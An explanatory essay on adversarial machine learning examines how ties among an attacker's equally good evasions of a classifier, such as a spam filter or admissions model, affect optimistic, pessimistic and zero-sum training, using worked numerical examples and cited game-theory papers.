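# Multiple optimal evasion strategies and what they mean for training against attackers

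## What does it mean for an attacker to have several best evasions?

An evasion attack changes an input to a deployed classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the standard example, an email provider trains a filter to separate spam from legitimate mail, and spammers reword their messages until they get through. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data before or during training. NIST counts work from 2004 on linear spam filters among the early demonstrations of evasion. Researchers have since evaded image classifiers, malware detectors and speech recognition systems by similar means.

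Much of the work on training against such attacks treats the attacker as solving an optimisation problem, choosing the best of all the available changes. But several changes may serve the attacker equally well and still harm the provider to very different degrees, or call for different corrections to the filter. A training method that plans for a single best evasion therefore depends on an assumption about which one the attacker will use.

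### The order of play

The learner trains and deploys the classifier, and the attacker then changes its inputs. The classifier is a rule with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as w. In a simple spam filter, w holds one weight for each word. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Training means choosing w so that the filter makes few errors on a collection of labelled messages.

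The learner moves first, fixing w and deploying the filter. The attacker then studies the filter and changes a message x into x′. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. They found other orders of play a poor fit. If both sides move at once, the attacker must know nothing about the chosen filter, but a spammer can learn about it by probing it. If the attacker moves first, the learner sees the spammer's future messages in advance and only has to train on them.

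The simplest version of the model assumes that the attacker knows w completely. Security researchers call this a white-box attack, and NIST calls the assumption very strong and useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The assumption is less unrealistic than it sounds, because attackers who can only submit inputs and see the results also succeed, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

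In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell a legitimate order confirmation from a spam message that read "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Changing the wording to "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." was enough to evade it. The two versions are close in meaning, and the vectors that represent them have a cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. A string of random letters scored 0.443 on the attacker's formula, compared with 0.869 for the rewording, and lower scores are better for the attacker. But recipients are unlikely to click on gibberish, so it makes sense for a model to limit the changes that the attacker may make. For instance, a minimum similarity of 0.9 allows the rewording but rules out the random letters, whose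 similarity to the original was 0.735.

### A set of best responses

F(w, x′) is the learner's loss when the filter has parameters w and the attacker sends x′, and f(w, x′) is the attacker's cost, which the attacker wants to keep low. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024), F is the sum of the classifier's loss on ordinary data and its loss on the attacker's data, while f measures how far the attacker's data fail to fool the classifier. Brückner and Scheffer also include the extent of the alteration in the attacker's cost. In both models, x′ can be one message or a whole batch.

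If A(x) denotes the permitted alterations of x, the attacker's best responses to w form the set

S(w) = { x′ ∈ A(x) : f(w, x′) ≤ f(w, z) for every z ∈ A(x) }.

S(w) contains all the permitted alterations that are best by the attacker's own measure. A tie occurs when S(w) has more than one member.

An invented example shows how a tie between evasions can matter. An email provider must choose between a lax filter and a strict one. With some effort, a spammer can get past either filter using a short text, a large picture or a video. Larger messages cost the provider more to process and store. The strict filter also loses some legitimate mail, which adds 3 to the provider's loss whatever the spammer does.

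| Evasion | Lax filter: attacker's cost f | Lax filter: learner's loss F | Strict filter: attacker's cost f | Strict filter: learner's loss F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Large picture | 1 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Video | 4 | 40 | 5 | 43 |

Against the strict filter, the spammer has one best evasion, the short text, and the provider loses 5. Against the lax filter, the short text and the picture tie at a cost of 1, so S(w) has two members, and the provider loses either 2 or 10 depending on which one the spammer sends. The provider can't yet choose the filter with the smallest loss given the attacker's response, because the attacker has two best responses to the lax filter.

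This difficulty is known in bilevel optimisation, where one constraint of a problem is that another variable solves a second optimisation problem. *Necessary optimality conditions in pessimistic bilevel programming* (Dempe, Mordukhovich and Zemkoho, 2012) puts quotation marks around "min" in the leader's problem because the minimisation is ambiguous unless the follower's best response is unique. Resolving the ambiguity requires a tie-breaking rule, which is an assumption about which member of S(w) the attacker picks.

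### The optimistic and the pessimistic rule

The optimistic model assumes that the attacker picks the member of S(w) that hurts the learner least. The learner then solves

minimise over w: min { F(w, x′) : x′ ∈ S(w) }.

The pessimistic model assumes that the attacker picks the member that hurts the learner most:

minimise over w: max { F(w, x′) : x′ ∈ S(w) }.

The optimistic and pessimistic problems can lead to different classifiers. In the spam example, the optimistic provider expects to lose 2 with the lax filter and 5 with the strict one, so it deploys the lax filter. The pessimistic provider expects to lose 10 with the lax filter and 5 with the strict one, so it deploys the strict filter. Game theorists call a solution of the optimistic problem a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and a solution of the pessimistic problem a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

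Most papers on evasion that address ties directly use the pessimistic rule. Brückner and Scheffer defined their game with a maximum over the attacker's optimal responses, although they then chose cost functions under which ties make no difference. Benfield and colleagues (2024) argue that the optimistic rule is better suited to attacks on training data, where the learner is the follower. The learner fits a model to whatever data arrive and has no reason to pick the more harmful of two equally good fits. A spammer responding to a finished filter is less likely to break ties in the learner's favor. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) applies the same reasoning to predicting numbers such as house prices, and describes the pessimistic model as the one that assumes no cooperation between the two sides.

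That argument supports caution more than it supports a prediction. If a spammer preferred to harm the provider, f would include that preference, and the picture would be strictly better for the spammer than the short text. If f is complete, an attacker facing a tie is indifferent and may choose by habit or use whichever option the attacking software finds first. The pessimistic rule protects the learner whichever option the attacker chooses, and using it doesn't imply that the worst one is likely.

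The optimistic rule can be justified without assuming the attacker's goodwill. Suppose the provider can adjust the lax filter so that pictures are very slightly harder to get through than text. The spammer then strictly prefers text, and the provider loses about 2, as the optimistic model predicts. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) attributes to von Stengel and Zamir the general result that, for almost any payoffs in a finite Stackelberg game, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value even if the follower does not break ties in its favour. This argument requires that a suitable adjustment be available. In *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) examined the argument for security games, where a defender protects targets against an attacker and the optimistic rule is standard, and concluded that many published results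 may be overly optimistic.

### When the attacker's gain is the learner's loss

Both rules leave the attacker free to have aims of its own. A simpler family of models removes that freedom. In a zero-sum game the attacker's gain is exactly the learner's loss, so that f = −F. The best responses are then the alterations that raise F as high as it will go, and all of them give the same F. The minimum and the maximum over S(w) coincide, and both problems reduce to

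minimise over w: max { F(w, x′) : x′ ∈ A(x) }.

This resembles the pessimistic problem, but the maximum now runs over everything the attacker could do, including evasions it would have no reason to choose. In the spam example, these include the video, which costs the spammer 4 when an evasion costing 1 would work. The provider prepares for a loss of 40 with the lax filter or 43 with the strict one, so it picks the lax filter, whereas under the pessimistic model it picks the strict one. Despite its name, the pessimistic model assumes that the attacker acts in its own interest, and it assumes the worst for the provider only when several evasions are equally good for the attacker.

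Brückner and Scheffer doubted that spam is a zero-sum game. A fraudster wants to maximise the profit from stolen account details, while the mail provider wants to catch as much spam as possible and block almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict, but the fraudster earns nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate message or when the provider's storage bills rise. A learner that assumes the attacker only wants to harm it may therefore prepare for attacks that no one would make, and end up with a worse filter. The two sides' aims also differ in the house-price model of Benfield and colleagues, where a homeowner lies about the distance to the railway station to raise the valuation to a chosen target above the true price. The homeowner wants to minimise the valuation's squared distance from that target, while the surveyor wants to minimise its squared distance from the true price. A bigger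 lie could overshoot the target, which would increase the surveyor's error but also leave the homeowner worse off.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The zero-sum form nonetheless dominates the training of neural networks against evasion. Adversarial training alters the training inputs at each step so as to raise the current model's loss as far as possible, and then updates the model on the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical statement. If L(w, x′, y) is the loss on an altered input x′ whose correct label is y, the learner solves

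minimise over w: the average over examples (x, y) of max { L(w, x′, y) : x′ ∈ A(x) }.

The inner maximum is the robust loss on one example, and the attacker's task is to find it. For images, A(x) usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the same pixel in x by more than a fixed amount. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss and moves the image back into A(x) if the step leaves it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly but only 6.4% of images altered by a one-step attack. An adversarially trained network of the same design classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack in their main comparison. NIST still ranks adversarial training among the most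 promising defences, but notes that it tends to lower accuracy.

The zero-sum description fits the theory better than the practice. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) starts from a game over classification errors, which the learner wants to minimise and the attacker to maximise. The error on each example jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods cannot work with it. Practitioners replace it with a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so a learner who lowers it also limits the error, but an attacker who raises it does not necessarily raise the error.

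In an example from Robey and colleagues with 100 classes, one alteration leaves the correct class with a probability of 1.1% and every other class with 1% or less, so the classifier is still right although the cross-entropy is about 4.5. Another alteration gives the correct class 49.9% and a wrong class 50.1%, so the classifier is wrong although the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy chooses the first alteration and fails to cause an error. Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, and the learner minimises the cross-entropy at the resulting input. Ties matter again in this version, because with more than two classes, two alterations can have the same margin but different cross-entropies.

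### Three things a tie can upset

A tie between evasions can change the loss the learner can count on, as when the provider who expected to lose 2 loses 10. It can also leave the learner without a best classifier to choose. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that, for the games it covers, an optimistic equilibrium always exists but a pessimistic one does not always exist. Finally, a tie can change the direction of a training step, because two alterations that raise the loss equally may call for different corrections to w. This can happen even in a zero-sum game. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from many random starting points ended at widely separated alterations with very similar losses. They trained on only one alteration at each step, citing Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the gradients of maxima.

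## When do several best evasions arise, and when does the choice among them matter?

The simplest source of ties is an attacker who cares only about getting through. Suppose a spammer's cost f is 0 for a message the filter delivers and 1 for a message it blocks. Every permitted rewording that reaches the inbox then has the same cost, so S(w) contains all of them. This spammer doesn't care how far below the filter's threshold a message scores, or whether it is one line of text or a large picture.

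Most models also subtract a penalty from the attacker's payoff for making the change, which removes many of these ties but leaves others. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, studies such models. Its usual examples are applicants for a loan or a university place who change their features to win a favourable decision. These applicants play the attacker's role, whether or not they mean any harm.

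Suppose the classifier multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and accepts every applicant whose score reaches a threshold. Raising feature i by one unit adds w_i to the score and costs c_i, so each unit of money spent on feature i adds w_i/c_i points. An applicant who falls short does best to spend on the feature with the highest ratio. If two features share the highest ratio, she can spend on either or divide her money between them. For example, suppose an hour of test practice adds 2 points and costs 1, and an hour of interview coaching adds 3 points and costs 1.5. An applicant who is 6 points short can reach the threshold at a cost of 3 by buying three hours of practice, two hours of coaching, or an hour and a half of practice and one hour of coaching.

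Applicants can also be indifferent between changing their features and doing nothing. If a place is worth exactly 3 to this applicant, she gains nothing overall by spending 3 to get it, so leaving her features alone is also a best response.

Other ties arise because the classifier uses only part of the input. A filter that counts words gives two messages the same score if they differ only in word order, and a filter that checks only the text gives the same score whatever the spammer attaches. If two such messages are otherwise equally good for the spammer, they tie, and changing the filter's word weights cannot break the tie.

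Redundant parameters have a similar effect. If a spammer chooses the settings of a program that writes the messages, doubling one setting while halving another may produce the same message, so the two combinations of settings tie. The learner's parameters can also be redundant. If a filter stores two weights for the same word and uses only their sum, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes w but not how the filter scores messages, so every tie remains.

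### One tie in two models of admissions

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) analyses the case where several features are equally cost-effective to manipulate. Its main example is the SAT, a US college admissions test. Preparatory courses can raise a student's score without making her better prepared for college, so the learner's goal is to judge applicants by their features before manipulation. It incurs one penalty for accepting an unqualified applicant and another for rejecting a qualified one. Hu and colleagues prove that an applicant who manipulates may divide her spending in any way among the most cost-effective features, as long as she ends exactly at the threshold. They also say that a learner who knows the applicants' costs can still anticipate the manipulation and avoid errors, even when the best manipulation is not unique.

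The tie is harmless in this model because every best manipulation ends in acceptance and none changes whether the applicant was qualified. The learner's errors arise instead because manipulation costs some groups less than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one feature, that applicants are qualified from 0.6 upwards and that a place is worth 1 to each of them. Raising the feature by 0.1 costs 0.5 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, so applicants will raise it by up to 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. A threshold of 0.8 sorts the advantaged group correctly but rejects qualified members of the other group between 0.6 and 0.7. Lowering it to 0.7 sorts the disadvantaged group correctly but accepts unqualified members of the advantaged group between 0.5 and 0.6. Hu and colleagues show that any threshold worth considering lies between two such values, and that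 its errors favour the advantaged group.

The same tie does affect the learner in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026), where changes can be genuine. Coursework, for example, can make an applicant better prepared and also raise her score. The true label depends on her features after the change, so the learner has to predict how she will change. Two features can raise her score equally per unit of effort but differ in how much they improve her real prospects.

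Suppose each applicant in a group has a 30% chance of succeeding at university. Coursework would raise that chance to 60%, interview coaching would leave it at 30%, and either would bring the applicant to the threshold at the same cost. The classifier accepts all of them, so it is wrong about 40% of those who choose coursework and 70% of those who choose coaching. If the learner gives coursework slightly more weight, the whole group chooses it; with slightly less, they all choose coaching. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the training loss "may jump across the tie hyperplanes", the sets of weights where two features have equal ratios.

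They make the response unique by assuming that a tied applicant moves the feature listed first. Their training program treats the choice of feature and the decision to move as fixed when it computes the slope of the loss. The slope is correct on either side of a tie but does not account for the jump between them. As a partial safeguard, the program measures the loss on separate data after each pass and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

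### A test for whether the choice matters

The two models differ in whether the tied responses give the learner the same loss. In general, the choice among the attacker's best evasions leaves the learner's loss at w unchanged if and only if F(w, x′) is the same for every x′ in S(w).

The proof has two cases. If F has a single value on S(w), the learner's loss is that value under any tie-breaking rule, because the attacker always picks a member of S(w). If F has different values at two members of S(w), both are optimal for the attacker but cause different losses, so the choice matters. The choice is therefore irrelevant exactly when the optimistic and pessimistic losses at w are equal.

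A unique best evasion always passes the test, but some ties pass too. The tie between features in the model of Hu and colleagues passes, while the tie between manipulating and staying put fails because the classifier accepts the applicant in one case and rejects her in the other. Two program settings that produce the same message pass if the learner's loss depends only on the message. The test applies to one w at a time, so a learner who compares several classifiers must check each one. It covers only the size of the loss, not the direction of a training step.

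In a zero-sum game, the choice among the attacker's best evasions never matters to the defender. All evasions in S(w), the set of best evasions against model w, give the attacker's objective f the same value, so they also give the defender's objective F = −f the same value. The same is true whenever w and f together determine F. For example, an email provider's objective may combine −f with its loss on legitimate mail, which depends on w but not on what the spammer sends.

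The choice among best evasions can make no difference to the learner even when the two sides' losses are not exact opposites. Suppose that a filter gives each message a suspicion score s. As s rises, the learner's loss on a spam message falls and the attacker's loss strictly rises, though the two curves can have quite different shapes. The attacker wants the lowest score that a permitted change can achieve, so all best evasions of a given message have the same score, and the learner's loss is the same for all of them.

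This argument fails if the attacker's cost is flat over some range of scores, as it is for the spammer who only wants to get through. Messages with very different scores then tie for the attacker, but a smooth surrogate loss gives the learner a different loss for each. The argument can also fail when several messages share one budget. Suppose that two spam messages each start with a score of 2, and that the spammer can lower the scores by 2 in total and has a cost equal to their sum. The spammer is indifferent between final scores of (0, 2) and (1, 1). With the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), the learner's total loss is about 0.82 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. Adding a penalty for the size of each change to the attacker's cost can create ties as well, although a penalty that grows with the square of the change rules out the tie between equally cost-effective features.

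### Two routes

When F varies over S(w), a tie can leave the pessimistic learner without a best classifier. Suppose the attacker can take either of two routes past a defence. The learner puts weight w, between 0 and 1, on watching route 1 and 1 − w on route 2. The attacker's penalty for taking a route equals the weight on that route. The learner loses 4 − 4w if the attacker takes route 1, where watching also limits the damage, and 5 if the attacker takes route 2.

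| w | Attacker's best route | Optimistic loss | Pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 0.499 | 1 | 2.004 | 2.004 |
| 0.5 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.51 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Below w = 0.5 the attacker takes route 1, and the learner's loss falls towards 2 as w rises. Above 0.5 the attacker takes route 2 and the learner loses 5. At 0.5 the attacker loses 0.5 on either route. The optimistic learner chooses w = 0.5 and expects to lose 2. The pessimistic learner can get its loss arbitrarily close to 2 but can't reach it, because at 0.5 the pessimistic loss is 5. The pessimistic problem therefore has an infimum of 2 and no minimiser.

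Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single–level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, explain such cases by a lack of lower semicontinuity, which means that a function's value at a point may drop suddenly below nearby values but never jump above them. They remark that it is very easy to find problems whose optimistic version has a solution while the pessimistic version has none.

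The difference arises because S(w) gains a member at w = 0.5. Route 1 is a best response for every w below 0.5, and because the costs change continuously it remains one at 0.5, where route 2 becomes one too. Adding a member to S(w) can lower the minimum of F over the set but can't raise it, so the optimistic loss never jumps up. It can also raise the maximum, which is why the pessimistic loss rises here from almost 2 to 5. The argument for the optimistic case holds whenever both sides' losses are continuous, the attacker's options are the same for every w, and both sides' sets of options are closed and bounded.

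The pessimistic problem has a solution in many cases. If F passes the constancy test at every w, the two problems are the same, and under the conditions just given they have the same solution. *Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Wiesemann, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2013) gives other conditions that guarantee a solution for a related problem, in which certain constraints must hold whichever best response the follower picks.

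The lack of a minimiser need not matter much in practice, because the learner can set w = 0.49 and lose 2.04, as long as the attacker notices that route 1 is better by 0.02. The bigger danger is that a training program may raise w too far. Each small increase in w lowers the loss at the same rate until w reaches 0.5, so the slope doesn't show where to stop. Guo and colleagues, who studied patrols that protect targets, score each strategy by the best result the defender can guarantee with strategies arbitrarily close to it. On that measure, w = 0.5 has a value of 2. They prove that a strategy with the best possible guarantee always exists, even when the pessimistic problem has no solution.

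### Isolated and persistent ties

In a second version of the example, both routes are equally good for the attacker at every w. Route 2 always gives the learner a loss of 5, so the pessimistic loss is 5 for every w, and moving w from 0.5 to 0.49 no longer helps. This tie is persistent because it remains under every small change of w, whereas the tie in the original example is isolated because a small change of w removes it.

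The pessimistic problem now has a solution, but it doesn't help the learner choose, because every w gives the same pessimistic loss. Still, w = 1 is a sensible choice, because it reduces the loss on route 1 to 0 and does no harm if the attacker takes route 2. Stein and Zemkoho mention a compromise that many recent papers study, in which the learner minimises a weighted average of the optimistic and pessimistic losses. Any positive weight on the optimistic loss selects w = 1 here. In the original example, the average has a minimiser only if all the weight goes to the optimistic loss, because any weight on the pessimistic loss keeps the average at w = 0.5 above 2.

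A learner that can't remove a persistent tie may still be able to limit the damage. In an example from Stein and Zemkoho, the leader chooses two non-negative quantities x₁ and x₂ that add up to at most 6. The follower then chooses non-negative y₁ and y₂ to maximize y₁ + y₂, which can be at most 15 − x₁ − 2x₂. Every split of that maximum between y₁ and y₂ is equally good for the follower, but the split affects the leader's gain, which is 5x₁ + 8x₂ + 4y₁ − y₂.

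The optimistic leader picks x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 0, which leaves the follower a total of 9 to allocate. The leader expects the follower to put everything into y₁, for a gain of 66, but gains only 21 if the follower puts everything into y₂. The pessimistic leader picks x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6, which leaves a total of 3 and guarantees a gain of 45. The follower is indifferent between y₁ and y₂ in both cases, but its choice affects the pessimistic leader's gain much less because it has a smaller total to allocate.

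The tie between two features with equal w_i/c_i is isolated, since a slight increase in one weight breaks it. Ties between messages that look identical to the filter are persistent. Most ties are also persistent for a spammer who only wants to get through, because a message that scores well below the threshold still passes after a small change to the filter. The tie between manipulating and staying put is isolated for any one applicant, because a small change in the threshold breaks it, though the same change may leave another applicant indifferent.

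Guo and colleagues found persistent ties in security games too. They call two targets identical if the attacker's payoffs from them are equal whatever the defender does. The defender may be able to steer the attacker towards a group of identical targets, but it then has to plan for an attack on the one that is worst for the defender.

The optimistic rule assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The usual argument for it is that the defender can steer the attacker with a slight adjustment, but this applies only to isolated ties. The rule also becomes ambiguous when there are several defenders, according to *Multidefender Security Games* (2015). If a spammer is indifferent between the customers of two email providers, a choice that favours one provider harms the other.

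A single learner may also be able to break a tie, but not in the direction it wants. In the original two-route example, the learner can lower w slightly for a loss of about 2, whereas raising it slightly leads to a loss of 5. Guo and colleagues describe a case where no small change works well. A defender has one patrol, four targets and four possible schedules, each covering certain targets. Under the optimistic solution, the defender uses three of the schedules equally often and expects an attack on the second target, for a loss of 1/3. But no nearby mix of schedules makes the attacker strictly prefer that target, and the lowest loss the defender can bring about with a nearby mix is close to 2/3. The defender does better with a quite different mix, which uses the first and fourth schedules about equally and secures a loss close to 1/2.

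### Why optimised classifiers end up at ties

Learners strengthen the defence where the attacker is active, which helps until another option becomes just as attractive. They therefore tend to reach ties, even though the tie in the two-route example occurs at a single value of w that a random choice would almost certainly miss. Guo and colleagues call ties a "fundamentally recurring situation" in security games for this reason. Algorithms are meant to avoid giving any target too much or too little protection, which usually produces a tie. When the patrol in their example can cover any target freely, the best plan gives one target a coverage of 1/5 and the other three 4/15 each, which leaves the attacker indifferent among all four.

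The linear classifier that is hardest to game also makes applicants indifferent among all their features. Suppose a lender chooses weights that add up to 1 and wants to make each point of an applicant's score as expensive as possible to gain. An applicant will raise the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, w_i/c_i. Call that ratio t. No weight can exceed t times its feature's cost, so adding up over all the features shows that t is at least 1 divided by the sum of the costs. It reaches that minimum only when all the ratios are equal. With costs of 1 and 3, equal weights let applicants gain a point for 2, while weights of 0.25 and 0.75 raise the cost to 4. A real lender also cares about accurate predictions and may stop short of equal ratios.

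Thresholds end up at ties for a similar reason. In the admissions example above, 0.8 is the right threshold for the advantaged group because it is the highest that an applicant at 0.6, the least qualified who deserves a place, would be willing to reach. She gives up 1 to gain a place worth 1, so she is indifferent between reaching the threshold and staying at 0.6.

But optimisation doesn't always lead to a tie. Stein and Zemkoho distinguish pessimistic solutions where the follower has several best responses from those where it has only one. In one of their examples, the leader chooses x, an indifferent follower picks any number between −x and x, and that number becomes the leader's loss. The pessimistic leader chooses x = 0, which leaves the follower only 0 to pick.

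When optimisation ends at a tie, a guarantee proved for one tie-breaking rule can fail under another. In the two-route example, a proof that w = 0.5 loses at most 2 is correct if a tied attacker takes route 1, but if the attacker takes route 2, the loss exceeds that bound by 3. A bound on the pessimistic loss holds for every rule. A bound proved for any other rule is certain to hold under the rest only where F is constant on S(w).

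One theorem of Shrivastava and colleagues depends on such a rule. They start with any linear classifier for applicants who don't manipulate, and raise its threshold by the most points that an applicant would pay for. They prove that the new classifier makes the same decision about every applicant after manipulation as the old one did before it. The proof assumes that an applicant exactly at the old threshold will manipulate to get in, even though she now has to pay the full value of acceptance to do so. If she doesn't, the new classifier rejects her although the old one accepted her.

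If scores vary continuously, almost no one is exactly indifferent between manipulating and not, so the failure hardly matters. It can matter when scores are rounded. Suppose that the advantaged group's scores come in steps of 0.1 and that 15% of the group score exactly 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, all of these people are indifferent, and if they choose not to manipulate, the learner wrongly rejects 15% of the group. Lowering the threshold to 0.79 solves the problem. The manipulation cost of reaching it from 0.6 is 0.95, which is less than the benefit of being accepted, while the cost from 0.5 is 1.45, which exceeds that benefit, so the unqualified applicants are still rejected.

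## Can a model be built so that the best evasion is unique?

The best evasion is unique if the attacker's cost function has a single minimum, and a modeller can choose a cost function that guarantees one. With the costs Brückner and Scheffer chose for their pessimistic model of spam filtering, the only ties left between best evasions are ones that don't affect the learner's loss.

### A squared cost for changing the message

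The filter uses a feature map φ to turn each message x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features, such as one number for each word. It blocks the message if the message's score, the weighted sum w·φ(x), is positive.

The sender pays for a high score and for changing the message. If there are n messages, the cost of turning x into x′ is

f(w, x′) = c ℓ(w·φ(x′)) + (ρ/2n) ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖².

Here ℓ is the sender's loss at a given score, c is the importance of the message, and ρ is the weight on the penalty for changes. The last factor is the squared distance between the old features and the new ones. Brückner and Scheffer assume that ℓ is convex, so its graph never bends downwards, and that its slope is continuous. They also assume that φ is surjective, which means every point in feature space belongs to at least one message. The sender can therefore pick any point u and write a message with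 those features.

Only one u can minimize the objective. Suppose two different points both minimized it, and consider the point halfway between them. Because ℓ is convex, the loss at the halfway point is at most the average of the losses at the two points. The halfway point's squared distance from φ(x) is strictly less than the average of their squared distances. It would therefore have a lower objective value than both minimizers, which is impossible.

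Many messages may still share the features u, for instance if they differ only in word order. But the learner's loss depends on a message only through its features, so it is the same for all of them. The maximum over best responses is therefore the loss at u, and the pessimistic problem becomes an ordinary one.

At the best point the slope of the sender's cost is zero, so c ℓ′(w·u) w + (ρ/n)(u − φ(x)) = 0. The change u − φ(x) must therefore be a multiple of w. In feature space, the best evasion is

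x′ = φ(x) + τw, where τ = −(nc/ρ) ℓ′(w·φ(x) + τ‖w‖²).

A single number τ now describes the sender's response for each message. The equation for τ has exactly one solution, because its left side rises with τ while its right side never rises. If the loss is the score itself, then τ = −nc/ρ for every filter. Brückner and Scheffer show that the game then reduces to a known kind of support vector machine, with different safety margins for spam and legitimate mail. If the loss is logistic, log(1 + e^score), the equation has to be solved numerically.

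The learner minimises its own loss over w and the τ's together, with these equations as constraints. That problem is generally not convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. A unique best evasion doesn't imply that the best classifier is unique or easy to find.

### Squared and absolute costs compared

Suppose a spam message has features (1, 1) and the filter's weights are w = (1, 1), so the message's score is 2. The spammer's loss is ½(score + 1)², and n, c and ρ are all 1. The slope of this loss is score + 1, and ‖w‖² = 2, so the equation is τ = −(2 + 2τ + 1), which gives τ = −1. The best evasion has features (0, 0) and a score of 0.

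Now suppose the spammer's cost is the sum of the absolute changes instead. Lowering the score by 1 costs 1, whichever feature the spammer lowers, and the best score is again 0. The spammer can reach it by lowering the first feature by 2, the second by 2, or each by 1. The points (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0) are therefore all optimal, as is every point on the line segment between the first two. Under the squared cost, the uneven choices are not optimal, because lowering one feature by 2 costs 2 but lowering both by 1 costs only 1.

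The learner's loss in the table is log(1 + e^(−score)). The last column gives the slope of this loss with respect to each of the two weights, with the evasion held fixed.

| Cost of changes | Best evasion | Attacker's total cost | Learner's loss | Slope in w, evasion fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.69 | (0, 0) |
| Absolute | (−1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.69 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Absolute | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.69 | (0, 0) |
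| Absolute | (1, −1) | 2.5 | 0.69 | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Under the absolute cost, the attacker's choice among the tied evasions doesn't change the learner's loss at w, but it does change the next training step. Training moves the weights against the slope of the loss, so it lowers the first weight and raises the second after the evasion (−1, 1), does the opposite after (1, −1), and leaves both unchanged after (0, 0).

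Either move makes the filter worse. Suppose that training on (−1, 1) changes the weights to (0.9, 1.1). That evasion would now score 0.2, which is better for the learner, but the spammer no longer sends it. Lowering the second feature now reduces the score more per unit of change, and the new best evasion, about (1, −0.9), scores −0.09. The learner's loss rises from 0.69 to 0.74.

Holding the evasion fixed gives the wrong slope under the squared cost too, but the error is easy to correct because the best evasion is unique. With the evasion fixed at (0, 0), the slope is zero, so training would stop at w = (1, 1). But the score after the best evasion is (w·φ(x) − ‖w‖²)/(1 + ‖w‖²), and lowering both weights to 0.9 raises this score from 0 to 0.07 and reduces the loss to 0.66. Brückner and Scheffer's learner can find this improvement because it uses the equation for τ to calculate how the evasion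 will change with w. Danskin's theorem can justify holding the evasion fixed in a zero-sum game, but this game isn't zero-sum.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real messages don't fill all of feature space. In their experiments, Brückner and Scheffer represented each email as a list of ones and zeros recording which words it contained, then trained the filters on features computed from these lists. There are only finitely many such lists, so the feature map can't be surjective.

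Restricting features to 0 or 1 can bring the ties back. Suppose that the two features in the example record whether the message contains each of two words, and that ρ is 3. The spammer's loss is 4.5 if it keeps both words. Deleting either one gives a loss of 2 for the score and 1.5 for the change, or 3.5 in total, and deleting both gives 0.5 + 3, which is also 3.5. The spammer has three best evasions because a squared change is the same as an absolute one when features are 0 or 1. The learner's loss is 0.31 if the spammer deletes one word and 0.69 if it deletes both. The formula for unrestricted features gives (0.4, 0.4), which is not a possible message, and a learner's loss of 0.37.

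Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, expect that the same simplification, treating binary features as continuous, will typically make the learner more defensive than is optimal, though less so than a worst-case strategy. At a given w, however, it can understate the danger, as it does here if the spammer deletes both words.

Upper and lower limits on the features are less of a problem. If the permitted points form a convex set, such as a box, the point halfway between any two of them is also permitted, so the proof of uniqueness still works. But the best evasion may no longer lie on the line φ(x) + τw, and its path can have a kink where a feature reaches its limit. Brückner and Scheffer say such constraints are the main difficulty in solving the general problem.

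If the permitted set is not convex, evasions can tie for best even with a squared cost. Suppose the spammer in the original example must keep at least one of the two features at 1 or more, so that the message still advertises its product. The evasions (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) then both have a cost of 2.25, and no other permitted evasion has a lower one.

Convexity of the loss matters for the same reason. A spammer that only wants to get through has a loss of 1 when blocked. With ρ = 1, moving from (1, 1) to (0, 0) also adds 1 to its loss, so evading the filter and doing nothing are equally good for the spammer. The learner's loss is 0.69 if the spammer evades and 0.13 if it does nothing. The theorem also excludes an attacker whose loss is the negative of the learner's, since the two can't both be convex unless they are linear. With a neural network, the attacker's loss may be convex in the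 score but not in the input, because the score is not a linear function of the input.

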